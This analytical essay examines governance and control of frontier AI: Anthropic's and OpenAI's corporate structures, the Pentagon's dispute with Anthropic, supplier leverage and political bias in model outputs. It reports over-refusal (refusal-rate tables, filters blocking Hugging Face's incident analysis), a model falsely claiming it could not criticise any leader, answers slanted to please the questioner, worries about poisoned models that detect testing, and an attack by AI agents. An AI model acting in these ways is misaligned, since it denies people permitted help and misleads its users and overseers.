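Anthropic set out who would govern it in a filing of October 26, 2026, shortly before it began selling shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two special shares with no economic rights. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Anthropic can't dilute this vote by issuing more stock. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share follows the public's votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

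The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other special share, which lets it choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic designed the Trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a task was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

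Anthropic's investors have little say. Amazon and Google, which supply Claude to their own cloud customers, are among the partners that mainly hold shares without ordinary votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic justified the founders' votes by saying the founders were especially well equipped to look after its mission. This arrangement stops a hostile billionaire from buying control of Claude on the stock market, but it also stops outsiders from using the market to remove the founders if they go wrong.

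It is less clear how far the Trust can restrain the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's pre-listing charter and concluded that any override had to be in the Trust's own agreement, which was not public in early October. The charter also entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain steps, including a transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This notice is a check on who obtains the weights, but it has little to do with how Anthropic runs the models it already serves.

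The Trust has indirect influence over models already in service. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Executives and staff decide how to train Claude and how to filter and restrict it after release. The trustees affect those decisions through their advice and the directors they choose. Frazier had seen no explicit rule requiring that even the release of a dangerous model go to the board.

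A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. The Foundation also owns 26% of the business. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, that the Foundation would keep control even if it sold that stake, because its power comes from a special share. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI includes continued nonprofit control among its terms.

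Of the agreements' safety provisions, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks the restructuring, puts most weight on the duty of the business's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' profits, in safety and security decisions. A Foundation committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, Stokel-Walker reports, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

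| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Trust chooses most, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | The Foundation chooses all of them |
| Who decides to release a model | The filing does not make this clear | The chief executive or a designated alternative |
| Who can overrule that decision | The board, through its supervision of management | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
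| Who uses the four powers from day to day | Executives and staff | Executives and staff |

OpenAI's supervisors overlap with the people they supervise. In June 2026, Altman sat on the Foundation's board, and nearly all of its directors also sat on the board of the business. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors must not be on the business's board. Paul Christiano, whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September, is one of the directors who now sit only on the Foundation's board, and he attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

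These rules deal mainly with who picks the directors and whether a new model is released, and they are much vaguer about models that people already use. Bracy notes that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". That leaves unclear whether the Foundation could claim authority over a patch that changes how ChatGPT discusses an election, or over a decision to cut off a country. Directors at either company could remove an executive who abused such a power, but only after they found out. Anthropic took its two best models offline in less than five hours in June, so an abuse could be complete before a board had arranged to meet.

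Directors can also be unable to enforce a decision that they have the legal authority to make. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over AI safety.

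OpenAI's employees had this influence because the company could not operate without them. In 2023 they used it to help the chief executive against the board. If executives led a plot to take power, however, the staff's refusal to cooperate might be the public's best protection. That protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the staff's work, and Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing.

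### Refusals, open models and rivals

Defenders of developer control reply that it can stop a coup as well as assist one. If plotters use a hosted model, the developer can filter their requests, close their accounts and keep records for the police. A developer would have a fair chance of catching amateur plotters this way, as Anthropic caught the hackers of September 2025. It would have a smaller chance against a government, which can install a model on its own network or order the developer to cooperate.

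Filters and records give no protection against a developer's own leaders if those leaders can exempt themselves from the filters and delete the records. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers enforce rules against misuse and audit their models for secret loyalties. Such rules protect the public only if they cover executives and the models a company uses internally, and if the executives can't fire the people who keep the records.

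Another reply is that spreading AI widely could make matters worse. Jeremy Howard, who defends open models, argues that restricting access is what concentrates power. But violent groups can also get open-weight models, and no developer can cut them off. Open weights also don't give everyone equal power, because the number of copies someone can run depends on how many computers they have. If a government can run ten million copies and its opponents can run ten thousand between them, the government has a thousand times as many AI workers, and its engineers can stop them from refusing orders.

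This is a good argument against expecting open weights to prevent tyranny, but a weaker one for leaving control with a few developers, since a government with that many computers could probably take over a hosted model too. Open weights obstruct the exclusive-access route if the open models are nearly as good as the best private ones. They also make it harder for one company to take AI away from everyone at once. Violent groups may kill a great many people without being able to govern anyone, so which danger is worse depends on how likely an AI-assisted plague is and how long an AI-assisted dictatorship would last.

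Some developers also say they want AI to be widely distributed. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that Altman argued for this in June and against control by a handful of companies or governments. However, a company can give hundreds of millions of people access to ChatGPT and still keep the power to overrule all of them.

Competition between developers is a more promising check. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plot inside one company would affect only some of them. Rivals' models could also help defenders find secret loyalties or resist hacking. This check works as long as the rivals are nearly equal. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a large one, and competitors might not notice because the leader would keep its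 best model private. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic presents such research as something it must achieve or lose to its rivals, so competition also pushes developers toward a decisive lead.

Rival companies can't do much to check a government that has authority over all of them. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each limited a model to customers the US government had approved. Developers in other countries are harder for Washington to command, but the Pentagon is unlikely to trust a foreign supplier with its most important systems.

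## Can a supplier use its control to coerce customers and governments?

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply chain risk, which lets the military keep the company's products out of its systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In the lawsuits that followed, the two sides argued over whether Anthropic could use its control of Claude to get what it wanted.

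A supplier can put pressure on a customer in several ways, and people on both sides of this dispute often ran them together.

| Kind of leverage | What the supplier does | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | Declines to start, renew or expand a deal | The customer's need for the product |
| Enforcing agreed terms | Holds the customer to limits in the contract, by complaining, suing or ending the deal | The contract and the courts |
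| Altering or disabling a model in use | Patches it, filters it, cuts off the customer or shuts it down | Technical control after deployment |

A supplier needs technical control after deployment only to alter or disable a model. It can refuse to sell a model, or sue a customer who copies it, without that control.

Refusing to sell access to a hosted model has almost the same effect as disabling it. The customer buys answers one request at a time, so when the supplier stops selling, whatever the customer has built on the model stops working. A customer with an installed copy loses only future versions.

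Leverage becomes coercion when a supplier threatens harm to make a customer do something. A supplier can also hurt a customer badly without demanding anything.

### Windsurf and Chinese-owned companies

Windsurf, a startup that made a coding assistant, offered its users several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. On June 3, 2025, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. On June 5, Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

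Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude, promoted Google's Gemini and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought Windsurf instead. Windsurf then got Claude back. Anthropic had not asked Windsurf to do anything, so the cutoff was a refusal to sell. Other startups could still conclude that they would lose Claude if they joined one of Anthropic's rivals.

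In early September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. Its terms already excluded customers in China, but some Chinese companies had reached Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help intelligence agencies, that they might build tools for the Chinese military, and that they could use Claude to train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

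That cost makes the security explanation more believable, although slowing down Chinese competitors also helps Anthropic. The rule applies however harmless a company's work is, so a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent could regain access only by changing owners. It also mainly affects companies that are honest about who owns them. That same month, Anthropic caught the hackers it linked to the Chinese state, who were using Claude despite the rule.

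### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The Pentagon has far more bargaining power than Windsurf. It had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans existed only in the contract. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two bans.

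On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

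Anthropic refused, and the clearest coercion in this dispute came from the government, its customer. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so the military still needed a supplier he was calling a danger.

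The government's case that Anthropic was the one applying pressure came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company. He described the restrictions as an attempt to gain a veto over operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

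A commander can't reasonably phone a company for permission in the middle of an operation, so the Pentagon was right to worry about a contract term requiring this, but it could decline to sign the contract. Michael's more alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic could do this only if it had access to the installed model.

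Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, swore that the company had no access to Claude models once they were installed. To change how an installed model behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Michael repeated the government's claim about a shutdown in a declaration on March 17, but a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government never produced evidence that Anthropic had access, and its lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

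### Two courts on updates, opacity and trust

The Pentagon had invoked two statutes, so *Anthropic v. Department of War* became two cases in two courts. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the government. Neither decision depended on Anthropic having a remote switch.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
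|---|---|---|
| Risk the statute covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
| Supplier's motive | Matters, because the statute is aimed at covert, hostile acts | Does not matter |
| Future updates | The Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it | The Pentagon will need new models, and Anthropic's training shapes each one |
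| Opacity | Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, as the government conceded | Weighing the risks of new technology is the defense secretary's job |
| Trust | Asking questions and insisting on terms do not make a supplier an adversary | The Pentagon may act on what a supplier does, even if its intentions are good |

The majority read its statute broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, a company that trains a model and limits its use does both. The judges wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

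The two courts considered updates over different periods. Lin focused on installation, when the Pentagon can test a new version, reject it and keep the old one. Nothing about a future version was therefore urgent enough to justify acting against Anthropic without warning. The D.C. Circuit, looking years ahead, wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", and whoever trains the next version will shape what the military can do with it. Lin gives the better account of what Anthropic could do to Claude during an operation, but the majority is right that a long-term customer also depends on future versions.

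A supplier could exploit that dependence by refusing to sell the next version or by training it to refuse certain tasks. Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Refusals can stop an agency from performing a function even if nobody shuts the model off, but the agency's staff will probably notice.

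Tests are less likely to catch a fault the supplier has deliberately hidden. Government lawyers called this "model poisoning". They argued that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges had similar worries. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, was concerned that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

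This is a reasonable technical worry, especially now that models often recognize when someone is testing them. Lin answered only that the government had offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss such a fault. But the worry applies equally to models from OpenAI or Google, so the Pentagon needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular if it was going to exclude only that company.

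Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael himself had written in a memo that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Officials who expected the company to sabotage its software would be unlikely to pursue a deal or discuss working with it.

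The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. That finding fits the order of events, but it fits less well with the government lawyers' claim to Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. A company willing to do that could still do it after signing the "all lawful uses" clause.

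The majority also deferred heavily to the Pentagon on national security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the same judges had declined to suspend the designation in April after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. In September they accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely without investigating every contractor's use of Claude.

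Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only deceptive, subversive acts because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, also fears that the government could use the law to coerce its suppliers.

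Supporters of the government think Lin underestimated the practical problem. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential tool. Some critics of the designation partly agree. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare argued that Hegseth had exceeded the statute, but granted that Claude raised concerns about the supplier's reliability.

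The two rulings can stand together because the statutes differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute in her case. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force for now. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

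### Should a developer be able to refuse?

A developer often knows better than its customers where its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also objected that existing law did not account for what AI can do with Americans' data, so a surveillance use could be lawful and still be dangerous. If developers had to supply their models for every lawful use, they could not act on either concern until Congress acted.

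Refusal also matters to the argument about coups, because the AI's suppliers might be among the few people left who can refuse to take part in one.

The objection is that elected governments, not an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide how to defend a country. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over the military, though Amodei had agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. A company that declines a contract does not stop the military if other companies will do the work, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. The objection would be much stronger if one developer were far ahead of the rest, or if all the leading developers refused the same thing, because private companies would then be setting defense policy in practice, whether or not they chose well.

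How a developer refuses also matters. Customers can plan around limits they know about before they come to depend on a model, and they can leave if they have enough time. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, whereas Windsurf got less than five days' notice. By this standard, Anthropic treated Windsurf worse than it treated the Pentagon, which accused it of coercion.

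### What restrains a supplier

A customer will give in to a threat if losing the model would cost more than obeying. The cost of losing it is roughly the daily cost of doing without it multiplied by the number of days needed to replace it. If a company would lose $20,000 a day without the model and needs 60 days to replace it, the supplier could demand anything that costs the company less than $1.2 million.

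Rival suppliers reduce a supplier's leverage by shortening the time customers need to switch, but they don't eliminate it. The Pentagon had other suppliers and still allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Customers who keep a second model tested and ready are harder to coerce.

Contracts can require notice before a cutoff, list the permitted reasons for one and set compensation. They work best against a supplier that wants to keep its reputation and can afford to pay damages. But a court may take months to award damages, and a small customer could fail in the meantime. Contracts also can't stop a government from ordering a cutoff, as the US government did in June 2026.

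A customer can ask for a fixed model version, which the developer promises to keep serving unchanged. This protects against unannounced updates, so a bank that has tested a model knows it will behave the same way next month. The developer can still cut off access, though, and a fixed version gradually falls behind newer ones. The developer also can't repair a fault in it without breaking the promise.

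An installed copy gives the most protection. Anthropic could not have cut the Pentagon's access as it cut Windsurf's, because the Pentagon's copy would have kept working. Few customers can get this arrangement, which requires suitable hardware or a cloud provider that both sides trust, and enough bargaining power to persuade a developer to let the weights leave its systems.

The Pentagon could also threaten its supplier. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it at least half of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it about the measures, and some doubted whether they should remain associated with it. A small country's health ministry that rents a hosted model from abroad can't threaten a developer in this way, so such governments are much more exposed to coercion by a supplier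 than the United States is.

### What the Pentagon's arrangement costs in safety

Anthropic's lack of access to Claude Gov helped it win before Judge Lin, but it also means the company can't intervene for safety. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the software that produces them can't block anything. If the model began to falsify intelligence summaries, Anthropic would find out only if the Pentagon told it.

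The Pentagon has its own reason to look for a fault like that, since false summaries would mislead its commanders. It could stop using the model or ask for a corrected one, so it may deal with accidents and misalignment reasonably well without Anthropic's help. But if the Pentagon's own leaders misused the model, for example by ordering mass surveillance of Americans, they would have no reason to tell Anthropic, which would depend entirely on a whistleblower to enforce its ban.

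The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives developers less reason to give up access to installed models. Anthropic had no way to reach the installed model, but the majority still counted the company as a risk because it trains the next model and limits military use. Developers can't stop training new models, so the easiest way for them to avoid the same label is to drop those limits.

The Pentagon could restore some of the lost oversight without giving Anthropic an off switch. An inspector with a security clearance who is independent of both Anthropic and the officials who use Claude could read the risk scores the software already records. This would help only if the inspector could report misuse to someone with the authority to stop it.

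## Do developers' content rules amount to censorship?

Even a developer that never cuts off anyone's access decides what its model will discuss and how. Strictly, censorship means a government suppressing speech. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a company does not violate it by declining to write something for a customer, who can still write it without help. Critics use "censorship" more broadly because so few companies supply the leading models. The same model may run a chatbot, a bank's help desk and a writing app, so one company's decision to avoid a subject can affect all three.

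Developers shape answers through training, system prompts (which most users never see) and classifiers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that the company keeps Claude politically neutral by rewarding balanced answers in training and including instructions on neutrality in the system prompt for every Claude.ai conversation. In 2025, a change to the system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Behavior learned in training is harder for others to undo than a system prompt. A business that builds an app on a model can add its own instructions, but they may not override a refusal the model has learned.

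### Four complaints

People who accuse AI companies of censorship may mean any of four things.

| Complaint | Example | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous help | A model won't write code that breaks into a computer | How much the help adds to what attackers already have, and how many honest users the filter blocks |
| Refusing lawful but disputed speech | A model won't write a protest flyer | Whether it refuses equally whoever the target is |
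| Slanting answers | A model argues one side of a tax debate more fully | Answers to matching questions from each side |
| Obeying a government's speech rules | A model won't mock a king because his country forbids it | Records of what governments asked for and what the company changed |

Only the last can involve censorship in the strict sense, and outsiders have difficulty telling when it has happened. For example, Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer criticizing the king of Thailand and mentioned the country's laws against insulting royalty. Google may have adjusted the model to comply with such laws, or the model may have learned to refuse from its training text, without any government's involvement.

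### Refusing to criticize governments

That refusal comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies on five countries that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that generally don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions, for opinions of them, and for material that justified or joked about violence against them. It repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

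In *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026), the models tested refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. The rate for China was 45%. The gap between permissive and restrictive countries varied widely from model to model.

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
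| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The two Chinese models, both from DeepSeek, had gaps about as large as those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 4, and smaller than that of Anthropic's Claude, so a gap alone isn't enough to show that a government gave orders. The two models that never refused had no gap, so a company can release a model without one.

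Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time, and refused every time for Xi Jinping, the Thai king and the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes claimed that it could not criticize any political leader, which was plainly untrue. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, against 47.5% for the other permissive countries. Taiwan's laws can't explain that, though the model may have learned to treat anything about Taiwan as delicate. (The Board's Taiwan figures for several other companies' models don't match its overall averages, probably because some rows carry the wrong name.)

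The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. Protesting is dangerous in countries that punish criticism, so a model may be reacting to the danger and not to the law. But the requests came from an address in Australia, where such flyers are legal. The Board wrote its requests only in English, ran the models mostly on American servers and switched off the cloud companies' extra filters, so users of DeepSeek's own app in China might have a very different experience.

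The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ranked eight models in 2025 by their openness to contested subjects. Grok 4 came first and GPT-5 second. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 came last and often refused to discuss politically sensitive topics. This is better evidence of a difference between Chinese and American models, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the Chinese government's demands and how much from the companies' own caution. The think tank found fewer refusals overall than in 2024, though some models quietly steered users away from what they had asked for. A count of refusals would not include such steering, or a history of China that left out a massacre.

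### Measuring slant

In the largest study of political slant, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge anonymous answers that 24 models gave to questions on 30 political topics. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly every model's answers leaned left.

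The study measures whether people perceive a slant, so it can't establish whether the answers are accurate. People can find an accurate answer slanted if the facts favor one party, or find a false one balanced. The study also can't show whether anyone at the companies intended the slant.

Another experiment suggests that the slant depends heavily on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70–77% of the time. That share fell to 14–43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked which answer an unidentified questioner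 wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the left lean is real but partly an attempt to please a questioner whom the models take for an academic. Their evidence for this motive is weaker than their evidence that the answers shift, since it relies partly on the models' own reports and on a correlation across only six models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found similar shifts in ten models across three countries when users changed their wording or stated their ideology. This behavior is closer to GPT-4o's flattery than to censorship, because the models tell each side more of what that side already believes instead of pushing everyone toward one party.

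Companies also test their own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political positions each. Another OpenAI model graded the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side more fully or inflaming the user. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models, and strongly worded liberal questions drew more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of bias, but most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers is probably higher.

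In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that compares a model's answers to matching left-wing and right-wing requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*. A Claude model did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample instead, the results differed most for Llama 4, which had the lowest score, partly because GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for polite answers that avoided the request.

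Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the Oversight Board's requests about restrictive countries. It treated the American left and right almost equally, but Xi Jinping and Donald Trump very differently. A company can do well on the kind of bias it chose to measure and still have a serious problem with another kind.

Researchers are also trying to train political slant out of models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses an AI judge that places each answer on a scale between a left-wing and a right-wing sample answer. It also scores helpfulness, so that a model can't do well by giving noncommittal answers. Whoever prepares the two samples still decides where the middle is.

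### The "woke AI" order

The US government has used its purchases to try to influence the output of language models. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. Their answers must be truthful and make uncertainty clear. The models must also be neutral and not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

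The rules became milder as officials put them into practice. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to write the conditions into new contracts and collect documents such as a developer's usage policy and test results. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged those who run them to comply. The memo expires after two years unless the government extends it. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the memo resembled ordinary rules for high-risk contracts and used the word "woke" only when citing the order's title.

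The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a standard contract clause. The March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma and would have made a company pay to remove its model if the government ended the contract over a violation. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version dropped the mention of diversity, equity and inclusion and gave companies written notice and a chance to fix a violation before termination. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had objections, including some to the neutrality principles. GSA issued a clause for immediate use around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking, and the Pentagon published its own guidance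 later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

A government may reasonably decide what software its staff use, and it may reasonably reject a partisan chatbot. The danger is that a developer could change the model it sells to everyone to keep one large customer. "Dogma" is also vague enough for each administration to apply it to its opponents' ideas. It is unclear whether the order has changed any model's answers. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's even-handedness test to the campaign against "woke AI", but Anthropic also had commercial reasons to show that Claude was neutral.

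Vought's memo also suggests that agencies ask whether a developer changed a model to comply with the regulations of any government other than the US federal government. The answers could expose Chinese or European influence, but they would not reveal changes that federal officials had requested.

In July 2026 the government went beyond its own purchases when the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, proposed treating secret ideological steering of a model as deception of consumers. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what people expect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* describes the proposal as a threat to sue over liberal content. Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, notes that all but one of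 the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board had data. A rule against secret steering would be useful if officials enforced it against slant in any direction, but the FTC's emphasis on progressive ideology makes that doubtful.

### When refusals hinder defense

Filters for dangerous content can also do harm, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent real attack commands from the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours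 instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left Hugging Face's systems.

In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) later identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic had tightened Fable's filter weeks earlier, knowing that the model would refuse more harmless requests. In this incident, Anthropic's filters impeded that work and did nothing to stop the attackers, who were running on OpenAI's models.

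Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, concluded that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Delangue's business depends on open models, and his company's account was more cautious. In it, the company advised defenders to have a model ready to run themselves and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company did not say how much time it lost, and nothing in its account suggests that the refusals let the attackers get further.

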